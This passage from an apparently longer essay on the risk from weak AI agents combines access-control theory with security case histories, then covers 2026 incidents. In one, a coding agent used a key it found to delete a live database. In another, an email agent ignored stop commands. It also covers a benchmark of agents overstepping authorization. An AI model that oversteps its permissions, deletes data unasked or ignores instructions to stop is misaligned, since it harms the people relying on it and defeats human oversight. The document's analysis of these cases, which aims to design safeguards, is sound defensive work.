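P performs most of the steps. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) shows how to calculate the smallest number of subjects that must act for a right to reach a new holder. Here the number is two. The paper also defines theft, in which a subject gains a right that none of its original holders grants. At the start, only K had the right to write to D, and K is passive and grants nothing. A's gain therefore counts as theft, even though P handed the right over.

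The graph contains no reason for P to cooperate. The test for sharing assumes that every subject does whatever would help the right to spread. If P is programmed never to put rights to the ledger in the tray, A will not get them, even though the graph contains a path. Miller and Shapiro therefore call the answer from such a test either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". Turning a "maybe" into a "no" requires examining how the programs along the path behave.

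Even the "no" only means that A can't gain the right. A may still be able to cause the same effect. If P will write a ledger entry for anyone who asks, A could have a false payment entered without gaining a right over D, just as Tymshare's customer never gained a right over BILL. Bishop discusses a similar gap for information. If somebody shows a user a document that the user has no right to read, the user learns what it says without gaining any rights. Bishop uses a second set of rules to trace where information can flow. An operator who cares about false payments similarly needs to ask which programs will act on the agent's requests.

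### What the theorems mean for weak agents

The 1976 result shows that it is possible, and in Miller and Shapiro's words "depressingly easy", to design rules that make the question of who might gain a right undecidable. People sometimes take it to mean that nobody can ever answer that question, which Miller and Shapiro call a misunderstanding. By 2003, other researchers had proved the question decidable for at least three protection systems. Harrison and colleagues made a similar point themselves by comparing protection systems to the grammars of programming languages. No procedure can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but people can still write a grammar for a particular language and prove that it is unambiguous.

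An operator can therefore choose an arrangement simple enough to check, and the easiest to check is complete separation. Miller and colleagues explain that in systems built on Hardy's tickets, no transfer can connect two parties that had no path between them already. If the agent's part of the system has no path to payroll, nothing the agent does within the rules will create one. For systems that need more connections, *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis from Purdue University, concludes that an extended take-grant model can find security flaws in existing computer systems. I doubt anyone could draw an accurate graph of a whole company, where rights also change hands through emails and favours, but drawing one for the payment system alone seems realistic.

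None of these theorems depends on skill, so the path from A to D exists whether the model behind A is excellent or poor. Skill affects whether the agent finds and follows the path, which is why the previous section defined reachable capabilities in terms of both the agent and its surroundings. In the worked example, A has to get P to act and then collect a right from a tray. An agent that makes many harmless-looking requests might manage this without a plan, especially if it runs every day and a failed request has no consequences.

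The calculation is probably more informative for weak agents than for strong ones, because it assumes that the system's rules hold. A very skilled agent might find a software flaw and get around the rules, which in effect adds an arrow to the graph. A weak agent is more likely to be limited to the arrows already there. If the graph gives a "no" for a weak agent, and the operator has also checked which programs act on the agent's requests, that is a better reason for confidence than the agent's low test scores. If the graph gives a "maybe", the operator can't tell much from the low scores about how easy the path is.

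### People and other AI models as deputies

A person can take P's place. An accounts clerk has permission to pay suppliers and routinely acts on other people's requests. If an agent emails the clerk a normal-looking invoice, the clerk may pay it, and the agent will have moved money without any access to the bank. Unlike Tymshare's compiler, a clerk can ask what the invoice is for or telephone the supplier. But a clerk can also be tired or in a hurry, and can make an exception to a rule that a program would have enforced.

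People also add arrows to the graph by sharing their own access. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, a standards group, describes a case in which Bob wants to let Carol use a file, but only Alice can change the list of people with access. If Alice is away, Bob may well give Carol his own login details, which would give her access to everything in his account. An employee who wants an agent to finish a job before the weekend might likewise give it their login details.

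Saltzer and Schroeder recommend separation of privilege, a safeguard that suits human deputies well. An action requires two keys, held by different people or programs, so deceiving one holder is not enough. For payments, a second employee would have to approve each one. The protection depends on the second employee checking the invoice independently, because an approval based only on the first employee's judgement adds very little.

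Another AI agent can also be a deputy. Suppose a company has a purchasing agent with a payment card, and the invoice agent can send it messages. Like the compiler, the purchasing agent has rights of its own and acts on requests from others. It receives both its owner's instructions and the invoice agent's messages as text, and its model may fail to tell them apart. The company can reduce this risk without relying on the model by having the harness, the program that carries out the model's requests, refuse any purchase that the requesting agent had no right to make.

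An agent can gain skill as well as access by using another model. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people could complete harmful tasks more successfully by combining a weak model that rarely refuses requests with a stronger model that refuses harmful ones than by using either model alone. Testing the weak model alone would therefore underestimate the skill available to an agent that can send questions to a stronger one.

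## People and programs that did much with little: security case histories

A graph of access rights can show that a path to a company's ledger exists, but not whether someone with modest skills would find it. Past break-ins and frauds give some evidence on this. In several, investigators recorded enough detail to separate the culprits' abilities from the access their victims had left open.

### An intruder who guessed passwords

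In August 1986, a computer at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California reported an accounting error because somebody had created a user account without a billing address. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer at the laboratory, helped to track down the intruder. In *Stalking the Wily Hacker*, Stoll (1988) explains that the laboratory chose to let the intruder keep his access while staff attached printers to the incoming lines, recorded what he typed and spent nearly a year tracing him to Germany. They watched him use their computer as a stepping stone to others, mainly at military bases and defence contractors.

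The intruder had no legitimate access to any of these computers. Over ten months he attacked about 450 of them, half of which were unavailable when he tried. On the other 220 he entered obvious account names and trivial passwords, with these results:

| Result | Share of the 220 computers |
|---|---|
| Refused all connections from Berkeley | 5% |
| Rejected the name or password | 82% |
| Gave away information about the system, but no access | 8% |
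| Gave limited access to databases or email | 1% |
| Gave an ordinary user's access | 2% |
| Gave a system manager's access | 2% |

Stoll counts the last three results as successes, for a total of about 5%, or eleven computers. But the intruder entered more than 30, so he probably got into most of them in other ways. One way was to search each computer he entered for passwords to others, which users had often left in files and saved emails. This was how he found the means to enter a Cray supercomputer.

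An attacker with a low success rate can still get in somewhere by trying many computers. If the attacker has an independent 5% chance of breaking into each computer, the chance of entering at least one of n computers is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 51% for 14 computers and 90% for 45. Repeated attempts helped the small AI models described earlier in much the same way. An attacker who can't start again at one company can also move on to another.

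The calculation assumes that nobody intervenes, and in 1986 hardly anybody did. Only five sites contacted the laboratory to report an attempted break-in. The intruder had been using a defence contractor's modems, and when the contractor tightened access to them, he came in by another route.

Stoll describes the man as "patient and plodding" and says he invented no new methods, relying instead on weaknesses that other people had already documented. But Stoll also describes an experienced programmer who knew several operating systems and used known software flaws to turn ordinary access into a system manager's access. A novice could have guessed the passwords but probably couldn't have done the rest. The man was also unusually patient. On one computer he created an account and left it untouched for six months before using it.

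The measurable damage was modest. Stoll puts the intruder's liability for computing time, network charges and the cost of tracking him at over $100,000. The little the intruder found that wasn't already public included abstracts of US Army plans for nuclear, biological and chemical warfare in central Europe. He thought he was damaging nothing and apparently never considered the most serious danger, which arose when he entered a computer that was controlling a medical experiment. Stoll believes a patient might have been severely injured if the laboratory had not caught him in time.

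His connections were too short for the laboratory to trace by telephone, so staff invented files about missile defence research and left them for him to find. He spent more than an hour reading them, long enough for technicians to complete the trace and locate him.

### A program that could not change its mind

On 2 November 1988, a program now called the Morris worm, after its author, began copying itself across the Internet, which was then mainly a network for American researchers. (A worm is a program that spreads through a network without human help.) According to GAO (1989), the investigative office of the US Congress, the Morris worm reportedly infected up to 6,000 of the more than 60,000 connected computers within hours and disrupted most of the country's major research centres.

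The worm could use only the methods its author had written into it, and it couldn't look for new ones or decide to stop. It exploited two flaws in software that many of the computers ran, and it took advantage of careless password management. It spread so far because thousands of computers had the same weaknesses. Each site looked after its own security, and some had nobody who knew how to. No organisation was responsible for warning everyone or distributing repairs.

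Experts, mostly at universities, cleared the worm from most sites in two days. GAO found no permanent damage, but sites lost staff time and computing time because the worm's copies used up their computers' capacity. It also concluded that a few changes to the program could have caused widespread damage and exposed private information. The damage was therefore limited partly by the response and partly by what the author had left out of the program.

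Writing the worm that disrupted a tenth of the Internet took real expertise, but once it existed, it needed no intelligence to spread. Using a tool can take much less skill than creating it, so an agent that couldn't write such a program might still be able to run one that it found or received.

### Passwords for sale

Lapsus$ was a loose group of hackers, based mainly in the United Kingdom and Brazil, that broke into well-known companies and government agencies in 2021 and 2022. In April 2022 it had eight to ten known members, some of them teenagers. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) gives the fullest official account. The Board, a US panel of government and industry members, drew on information from nearly 40 organisations and individuals. It couldn't always distinguish Lapsus$ attacks from those of related groups,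 so its findings cover all of them.

The attackers usually started with no access, but they could buy it. Criminals sell working passwords stolen with malware, and the Cyber Safety Review Board found that a low-skill attack could begin for a few thousand dollars. The attackers also tricked or bribed employees. One researcher told the Board that some staff in mobile phone shops accepted as little as $500 to $1,000 to transfer a customer's number to a criminal's phone, which then received the customer's login codes. Other attacks began at outsourcing firms, which had access to their clients' systems but sometimes had weaker defences.

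Once inside, the attackers looked for more passwords, as Stoll's intruder had done 35 years earlier. One organisation had listed its administrators' passwords in a spreadsheet, and another had left access keys in its internal chat. An attacker who uses a genuine password also looks like an employee, which makes the intrusion harder for the victim to notice.

The Board describes Lapsus$ as combining simple methods with advanced technical knowledge and a remarkable understanding of how its victims' businesses worked. The group did not use previously unknown software flaws, but a security company estimated that 40–60% of its break-ins involved exploiting Active Directory, the Microsoft software many organisations use to manage their accounts. Its members were also good at persuading people, which a measure of hacking skill alone would miss.

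The attackers copied the source code of several major companies' products, including code for more than 250 projects at one company. They also deleted a country's entire database of COVID-19 vaccination records. The FBI found no evidence that anyone had paid Lapsus$ a ransom, but other experts told the Board that some victims had.

The most resilient organisations had several layers of defence, including strong login checks, quick detection of suspicious account activity and a rehearsed response plan. They either repelled the attackers completely or recovered quickly. The Board also found that expensive security products could not replace basic upkeep. In one case, the attackers boasted in public that they had access, which gave the victim company a chance to interrupt the theft.

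This is good evidence that an operator can reduce an intruder's leverage without knowing how skilled the intruder is. For example, requiring a physical key as well as a password at login makes a stolen password less useful to a teenager, a spy or an AI agent.

Arrests probably ended the group's activity, though not at once. London police arrested seven people in March 2022, but five days later the group announced that it was "back from vacation". The FBI last saw it active in September 2022. The weaknesses it had exploited remained. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *2023 Year in Review* notes that attackers used similar techniques against the casino companies Caesars and MGM in September 2023.

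### A forgotten test account

In late November 2023, intruders guessed the password of an old test account at Microsoft. By the time the company detected them on 12 January 2024, they had copied emails and documents belonging to senior leaders and to staff in its security and legal departments. Microsoft (2024) reported that the attack did not result from a flaw in any of its products or services.

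Schneier (2024), in *Microsoft Executives Hacked*, asked how a test account could reach executives' email and why it had no second login check. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) explains that the intruders used the account to take over an old test application that still had extensive rights in the company's main systems, and those rights gave them access to the mailboxes. Microsoft also says that its current rules would require a second check if the same team set up the account today. The account was older than those rules, and nobody had updated it.

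The intruders reached more than the mailboxes. In January, Microsoft had no evidence that they had accessed its source code, but ITPro's *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems* reports that the company later confirmed they had. Even a victim with excellent records may need some time to learn the scale of an incident.

These intruders were highly capable. The US and British governments identify the group as Russia's foreign intelligence service. It made few guesses at each account, disguised where its traffic came from and knew how to misuse the application once it had control. A clumsier attacker might have set off an alarm with the first round of guesses. Microsoft found the intrusion by examining its logs and using what it already knew about the group's habits.

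The case is mainly useful as evidence about surroundings. It took an intelligence service to get in unnoticed, but anyone who controlled the disused test account had a route to the executives' email. An AI agent assigned to clean up old test systems would start with the access that the spies gained only after weeks of careful password guessing. It would still need some technical knowledge to notice the application's rights and use them. If Microsoft had followed the principle of least privilege, the application would not have had those rights.

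### Employees with ordinary access

A misaligned AI agent is more like a dishonest employee than an outside attacker, because the company gives it an account on the first day and it doesn't have to break in. The best-known study of dishonest employees is by the US Secret Service, which investigates financial crime, and CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

*Insider Threat Study* (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004) examined 23 incidents in American banking and finance between 1996 and 2002, involving 26 current or former employees and contractors. Fifteen of the incidents were frauds, four were thefts of intellectual property and four were acts of sabotage. The researchers found the cases in news reports, court databases and the Secret Service's own files. For each case, they worked backwards from the damage to when the insider first had the idea, and answered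 several hundred questions about the person, the technology and the organisation. They read investigators' reports and court records, and interviewed people at eight companies and 17 law enforcement and prosecuting agencies, as well as two of the insiders.

Most of the incidents took little technical skill:

- In 87% of them (20 of 23), the insiders used simple, legitimate commands, such as those for changing a customer's record.
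- In 78% (18 of 23), they were authorised users with active accounts at the time.
- In 70%, they exploited or tried to exploit weaknesses in applications or procedures, such as a missing check or a rule that let staff override one.
- Only 9% of the incidents involved a script or program.
- Only 23% of the insiders had technical jobs.

Two credit union employees who had permission to update credit reports took money to remove bad entries and invent good ones, causing losses of more than $215,000. They used only the access their work required, so the credit union could not have prevented the fraud by reducing their permissions. It could have required a second person to approve each change, or compared the changes with the documents meant to justify them.

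Losses across the study ranged from $168 to more than $691 million, and exceeded $500,000 in 30% of the incidents. The people involved mostly used the same kind of simple commands. There are too few cases for a proper statistical comparison, but what each person's account controlled must explain much of the range, since a currency trader can enter a false figure a million times larger than a cashier can.

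In 26% of the incidents, insiders gained extra access by using a colleague's account, sitting down at an unattended computer or tricking someone into helping. *Insider Threat Study* (Kowalski, Conway and colleagues, 2008), a later report from the same research programme, describes a customer service employee at a government agency who had limited authority to cancel bills. When a supervisor went on long-term sick leave, the employee obtained the supervisor's password and began reducing people's bills in return for a fee.

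The agency then promoted the employee to a department with no access to billing, but the employee kept the scheme going by recruiting a former colleague, who altered the bills on another supervisor's computer while that supervisor was out of the office. The scheme lasted 18 months and cost an estimated $3 million, almost all of which the agency recovered. In terms of the take-grant model, the promotion removed the employee's own arrow to the billing system, but the employee could still reach it through someone else's.

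Security software rarely caught the bank insiders. Randazzo and colleagues point out that most intrusion detection tools aren't designed to notice an employee who uses the right account and the normal commands. People outside the security staff detected 61% of the incidents, and customers alone detected 35%. Audits and monitoring caught 22%. The government billing scheme was discovered when a quality check found 32 large unexplained changes and an office manager saw the employee at a computer he had no reason to use. After the bank incidents were detected, system logs helped to identify the culprit in 74% of them.

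### Where skill made a difference

The same study contains evidence that skill matters. People in technical jobs committed all four acts of sabotage. The study is inconsistent about how many insiders had such jobs. Randazzo and colleagues describe the saboteurs in one place as the only four, but elsewhere give the share as 23% of 26 insiders, which is six.

One of the four had recently resigned over the size of his bonus. He had planted a program on his employer's network that later deleted 10 billion files on more than 1,300 servers, and repairs cost about $3 million. He had to write the program, distribute it and time it to cause the most disruption, which a bank clerk with no training could not have done.

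But technical staff have more access as well as more skill, and the study can't separate the effects of the two. Another saboteur, a systems specialist, lost his job, logged in the same evening and typed commands until the system shut down. A credit union dismissed an administrator and disabled his account, but forgot to close his remote connection or change the main password. He made the system unavailable for three days. In both cases, the employer's failure to remove access seems at least as important as the culprit's expertise. A company that makes a weak AI agent its system administrator gives it the same access these saboteurs had, without the training a person usually has before getting that access.

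The currency trader mentioned in the study's introduction is harder to classify. He lost his bank more than $600 million over about five years while appearing to be one of its stars. He had written much of the software the bank used to record and audit trades, and he kept changing it to hide his losses. This took skill, but it also took a supervisor who managed both the trader and the auditors, and who let the auditors know they should stop raising concerns in case the trader became frustrated and left. Better auditors would not have helped much while they reported to that supervisor.

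### What the records leave out

Case histories are a biased sample, because most attempts never become cases. Randazzo and colleagues warn that their 23 incidents may not be representative and that they can say nothing about unreported incidents. Kowalski and colleagues list some reasons organisations don't report incidents: the damage may be too small to justify a prosecution, the evidence may be too thin, or the victim may fear bad publicity. Some of the organisations that Lapsus$ attacked also declined to take part in the Cyber Safety Review Board's review.

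The missing cases bias the records in different ways. Failed attempts rarely make the news, and unskilled people presumably fail more often, so the records make low skill look more effective than it is. Some successful frauds also go unnoticed, and the people behind them are presumably better at hiding than those whom investigators caught, so the typical culprit looks less skilled than he or she is. Small losses are missing too, which makes the average incident look more expensive. Nobody knows how large these effects are, so we can't correct for them.

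The study gives the proportion of known culprits who had little technical skill. The safety of a weak agent depends instead on the proportion of weak actors who cause harm when they have access, which even a complete list of incidents would not show. Suppose a banking sector employs 100,000 clerks and 5,000 engineers. If one clerk in 10,000 and one engineer in 1,000 commit a serious fraud, there will be ten frauds by clerks and five by engineers. Two thirds of the culprits will be clerks, even though an engineer is ten times as likely to be one. So technical staff could be a much greater risk per person, even though only 23% of the insiders in the study had technical jobs. The study doesn't report how many technical staff the organisations employed.

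Stoll's figures are unusual because the printers recorded the intruder's failures as well as his successes. But they describe only one intruder, at a time when many computers still had their default passwords. Stoll suspected that the main difference between this man and other intruders was that somebody had noticed him.

Biased records matter less when the question is what is possible. A single well-documented case, such as the billing employee, refutes the claim that people without technical skill can't do serious damage, however many failures went unrecorded. The inability argument is a similar claim about weak AI models. Human cases can't refute it by themselves, but they make it harder to assume.

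### How people differ from AI agents

The first difference is that the bank insiders, though they had little technical skill, knew their offices, their colleagues and the usual excuses. One told the researchers that audits were most likely at the end of a month, quarter or year, and avoided those times. One account manager restored a customer's details after using them to steal, but was still identified from the logs. Small AI models, which often misjudge whether their own work has succeeded, would probably be worse at keeping up a deception for months. The study is therefore a better guide to harm that takes a few ordinary commands than to a long fraud.

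Human insiders and AI agents also differ in their motives. Money motivated 81% of the bank insiders, and a thief leaves a trail when he moves the money somewhere he can spend it. The account manager, for example, had a new card sent to his own address. An agent that deletes records to make a warning disappear leaves no payment for investigators to follow. Dishonest employees are also rare, and one clerk's dishonesty is little evidence that the next clerk is dishonest. But copies of an AI model share the same training, so a fault in one is probably present in all of them. If a company runs a thousand copies, they may all do the same harmful thing in the same situation.

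People also work slowly enough for others to notice. The billing scheme ran for 18 months and the trader's for about five years. In 85% of the bank incidents, somebody else knew at least part of what the insider intended or was doing. An agent could make 18 months' worth of changes in an afternoon, before any customer had received a wrong bill. An automatic check might spot such a burst more easily, but the company would need to have one that can stop the agent without waiting for a person.

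Fear of punishment restrains some people, though less than one might expect. Randazzo and colleagues found that 65% of the insiders had not considered the possible consequences. One said that he would not have entered his former employer's system if he had thought about them. The study can't show how many other employees thought about prison and did nothing. An AI agent has no career or freedom to lose, and it can't be stopped by arrest, as Lapsus$ apparently was. But an employer can record everything an agent does, limit it to a few actions an hour and switch it off on suspicion alone, none of which it could easily do to an employee.

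The table sets out what the surroundings contributed in each case, next to what the culprits had to supply themselves.

| Case | What the surroundings contributed | What the culprits supplied | What stopped them or limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley intruder, 1986–87 | Default passwords, passwords saved in files and emails, known flaws that nobody had repaired | Programming experience, great patience | One laboratory that noticed, watched and traced him |
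| Morris worm, 1988 | Thousands of computers with the same flaws, weak passwords, no central response | An expert author; the worm itself had no judgement | University experts, and the lack of destructive instructions |
| Lapsus$ and related groups, 2021–22 | Stolen passwords for sale, staff whom they could trick or bribe, suppliers with access | Persuasion, some advanced technical knowledge | Layered defences, arrests |
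| Microsoft, 2023–24 | A test account without a second login check, an old application with extensive rights | An intelligence service's skill, especially at hiding | The company's examination of its logs |
| Most bank insiders, 1996–2002 | Working accounts, authority to change records, weak checks | Knowledge of the business, usually little technical skill | Customers, colleagues and audits |
| Bank saboteurs, 1996–2002 | Access to important systems, in some cases still open after dismissal | Technical training, though not every act needed much of it | Mostly repairs after the damage |
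| Government billing employee | An absent supervisor's password, a colleague willing to help | Little technical skill | A quality check and an observant manager |

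## AI agents that did damage with access they had been given

Most of the bank insiders used accounts their employer had given them and commands they typed every day. AI agents have caused losses in much the same way. In two well-documented cases from 2026, an agent did something its operator had not asked for, but much of the damage came from how people had set up the keys, backups and approvals around it.

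### A startup's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. It kept its data with Railway, a company that rents out computing and storage. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds.

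The agent was working in staging, a test copy of the software where mistakes are supposed to be harmless, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It looked for a key, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The case closely resembles that of the invoice agent and the payroll password. PocketOS had let the agent read the file but had not authorised it to use the key, so this was escalation, even though the agent defeated no security measure.

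Accounts differ on how the agent got the key. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that the agent had been "granted" a key with full permissions. But Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane that the agent found the key on the user's machine.

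Crane and Railway disagree about why the key could do so much. Crane had created it to add and remove web addresses, and says Railway offered no way to limit a key to one operation or one environment. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered keys for a single project, which a customer could narrow to one environment. He concedes that the process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick" and that the easiest choice gave access to the whole account. Crane seems to be wrong about environments but may be right about operations, since Abdelwahab lists no key that works only for web addresses, apart from a login system for outside apps. If the addresses belonged to the live service, even a key limited to one environment might have been able to delete the live data.

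Two other conditions increased the damage. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the older route the agent used deleted the volume at once. Abdelwahab explains that this route was built for scripts, which rely on commands running immediately. A confirmation step can seem unnecessary for a script because somebody decides in advance what it will do, but nobody decides in advance what an agent will do. Railway also kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

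Railway recovered the data that Sunday, within 30 minutes of Cooper contacting Crane. The company keeps disaster backups at another site, and the agent's command had not destroyed them. Crane had first reported the permanent loss of three months of bookings, but PocketOS suffered only a weekend of disruption. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the older route.

Other customers can't count on the same help. On Railway's forum, a user named docrocket-mad asked for similar help after accidentally deleting data from a live database (*accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). One reply said Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made or enabled backups.

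Claude Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's flagship model at the time, and Crane stresses that PocketOS had not economised on the model. This was therefore not a case of a weak model doing harm, but the harm required little skill. The agent only had to read a file, recognise a key and send one request, which many weaker models could do. The flagship's extra skill also did not prevent the deletion, although a more skilled agent might have been expected to check what the volume contained.

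### An inbox and a lost instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. As Willison quotes her, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting and archiving messages without asking.

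Yue's explanation is that the real inbox was too big. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and when a long session approaches that limit, the harness replaces the earlier text with a shorter version. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* describes this process, called compaction. Yue believes the shortened version left out her instruction to wait. She had also removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find, but thought she might have missed something.

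Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., she then messaged the agent to ask what it was doing, told it not to do that, and twice told it to stop, but it carried on. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, it stopped only when she shut down its processes on the computer where it was running.

The size of the loss is uncertain. The figure of "hundreds" of emails comes from the agent's apology, and AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* says only that the agent reportedly tried to delete her emails. Archived messages still exist, and many email services keep deleted ones for a while.

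The agent's error was to act without approval, and three features of the set-up meant that Yue had to rush to her computer to stop it. The ban on deleting was only an instruction in the conversation, and the email account accepted every command. The agent could delete any number of messages before anyone checked. Yue also had no stop button that worked independently of the agent. If she had given it read-only access, she would have received her list of suggestions and kept her email, regardless of what the compaction left out.

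The successful weeks on the test inbox were also poor evidence about how the agent would handle the real one, because the test inbox never filled the model's memory and the fault appears only when the memory is full. Yue, quoted in Fortune (2026), said it was humbling to tell OpenClaw to "Confirm before acting" and then watch it quickly delete an inbox.

### A television series that an agent probably did not delete

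On 14 October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had erased the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality series. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season of a Swedish reality* (2026) repeated the newspaper's estimate that hundreds of days of work were lost. The broadcaster, TV4, had to move the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

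TV4 disputed the agent's role from the start. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 then investigated and concluded that human error at the production company was to blame and no AI was involved. TV4's explanation is more credible for now because the company has named a spokesperson and investigated, while the original claim rests on anonymous sources.

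Regardless of who deleted the edit, the loss was large because the backup had failed, though the surviving raw footage limited it. A person with the same access to that server could do as much damage as an agent.

The case also shows that counts of AI agent incidents can be unreliable if they are based on headlines, since a count made in mid-October would have included a destroyed television series. Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, mentions two more cases from July 2026, in which users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol said it had deleted a live database and almost all the files on a Mac. Both rest on the users' own posts. Companies that sell protection against rogue agents publish longer lists, but they profit from high numbers, so an entry on such a list is at best a reason to look for the original account.

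### How often agents overstep

Researchers at Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina have measured overstepping under controlled conditions (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*). They collected 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its user's instructions, turned each into a task, and varied those tasks to make 242 more. The 286 tasks cover ten areas of life and work, including travel, finance and healthcare.

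Each task has an instruction from the user, a test of whether the agent has finished, and a list of actions that the instruction did not authorise. An agent oversteps if it takes any action on the list, even if no one is harmed. In one task, the user asks why a program won't compile and lets the agent consult a forum. An agent that posts the user's code there under the user's name has overstepped, even if it returns with the correct fix. Zhang and colleagues left the unauthorised actions technically possible but made sure that the agent could finish every task without them. A simulated user answered questions but volunteered nothing.

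The tests covered GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. Each model ran at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. Another model judged the results, and a person who checked 100 runs agreed with its judgment on overstepping in 97. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs overall, with rates from 10.5% for the best combination to 26.6% for the worst.

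Zhang and colleagues read too much into their figure when they conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one. All the tasks were based on cases in which an agent had overstepped, and they put the agent under some pressure to do the same. The rate for everyday errands could be much lower. On the other hand, the study did not count overstepping that wasn't on a task's list, and it limited tasks to five minutes. The comparisons between conditions are more informative than the overall rate.

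More capable agents did not clearly overstep less. Across the 24 combinations, the share of tasks an agent completed did not correlate with how often it overstepped. GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each completed about 95% of their tasks, but GLM 5.3 had the worst result of all. More reasoning also made almost no difference, as the overstepping rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

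This is limited evidence about small models. Three of the four models completed nearly everything, which leaves little variation in skill to correlate with anything, and the study included no model small enough to run on a laptop. A much weaker model might overstep more because it misunderstands instructions, or less because it gets stuck. But a model that gets stuck can still overstep. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which completed 83.1% of its tasks, often kept exploring until it ran out of steps. In one task, it was asked to find a sales target in its workspace. It searched elsewhere on the computer, read a private finance file, and never finished the task.

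The agents were not much more careful when an unauthorised action would directly harm someone's safety or privacy. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 91 pairs of tasks, and agents took the action in 17.9% of runs when it would cause such harm and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. Another 87 pairs compared ordinary pressures with malicious text planted in the material the agent reads. Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and 17.6% with the planted text. PocketOS's agent also faced no attacker, only a mismatched credential.

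Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The gap remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. This suggests that having agents consult the user is a simple measure to try, though it doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, because agents may ask more readily in situations where they would have behaved well anyway.

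### Mistake or misalignment

One way to tell whether an agent was mistaken or misaligned is to ask what would have happened if somebody had corrected its false assumptions just before it acted. The correction would have stopped a mistaken agent, but it might only have helped a misaligned one pursue its goal.

In the PocketOS case, the agent acted as though the volume belonged only to the test environment. It might well have left the volume alone if it had known otherwise, so the loss of live data looks like a mistake. But the false assumption doesn't explain why the agent went looking for a key, or why it deleted something when nobody had asked it to. It would have done both even if the volume had contained only test data. Both actions fit a very ordinary misaligned aim, which is to remove whatever blocks the task by any means available. Abdelwahab offers a milder reading, in which an agent's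 interpretation of its task drifts.

Yue's case looks more like a mistake, since an agent can't follow an instruction that its harness has deleted. It is harder to explain why the agent continued after her later messages plainly told it to stop. It is unclear whether the model received those messages in time, since some harnesses hold new messages until the agent finishes what it is doing. If that happened, the fault would lie in the harness. If the model did read them and carried on, the deletion of the earlier instruction would not excuse it.

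The agents' own explanations are poor evidence of why they acted. When Crane asked for a reason, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed. Yue's agent told her that it remembered her instruction and had violated it. This contradicts her theory that the instruction was gone, but she had just repeated the instruction to the agent. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that models produce such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation so far, and that they tend to try to appease the user.

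Repeating the situation would give better evidence, because misalignment is a tendency and one event can't establish a tendency. An investigator could run the same agent a hundred times in a copy of PocketOS's system, with the volume clearly labelled as live in half of the runs. If the label stopped the deletions, the agent was probably mistaken. If the agent still deleted the labelled volume, or found another way to remove the obstacle, that would suggest it was pursuing an aim.

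The benchmarks give a partial answer for agents in general. Zhang and colleagues record what agents do but not why, so their 19.2% mixes both kinds of failure. Extra reasoning didn't help, which is some evidence against carelessness as the main cause. *DelegationBench* (2026), a related test of when agents should ask before acting, found that models ask for permission less often when they act than their own judgements suggest they should. So at least some overstepping doesn't come from failing to recognise when to ask. It could still come from a habit of finishing tasks without interruption, which training may reward.

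The rental companies would have suffered the same harm that Saturday whether the agent was mistaken or misaligned, but the distinction matters for choosing safeguards because some work only against mistakes.

| Safeguard | If the agent is mistaken | If the agent is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| A warning that the volume holds live data | Corrects the false assumption | The agent can confirm and continue |
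| Approval from a person, outside the agent's control | Works if the person checks | Works if the person checks and the agent can't mislead them |
| A key that works only for the task | Limits the damage | Limits the damage, but the agent may look for another key |
| A 48-hour delay before deletion | Gives people time to notice | Less reliable, since the agent might hide the deletion or cancel the delay |
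| A backup the agent can't reach | Restores the data | Restores the data |
| Retraining the model | Often unnecessary | Needed, because every copy is likely to have the same fault |

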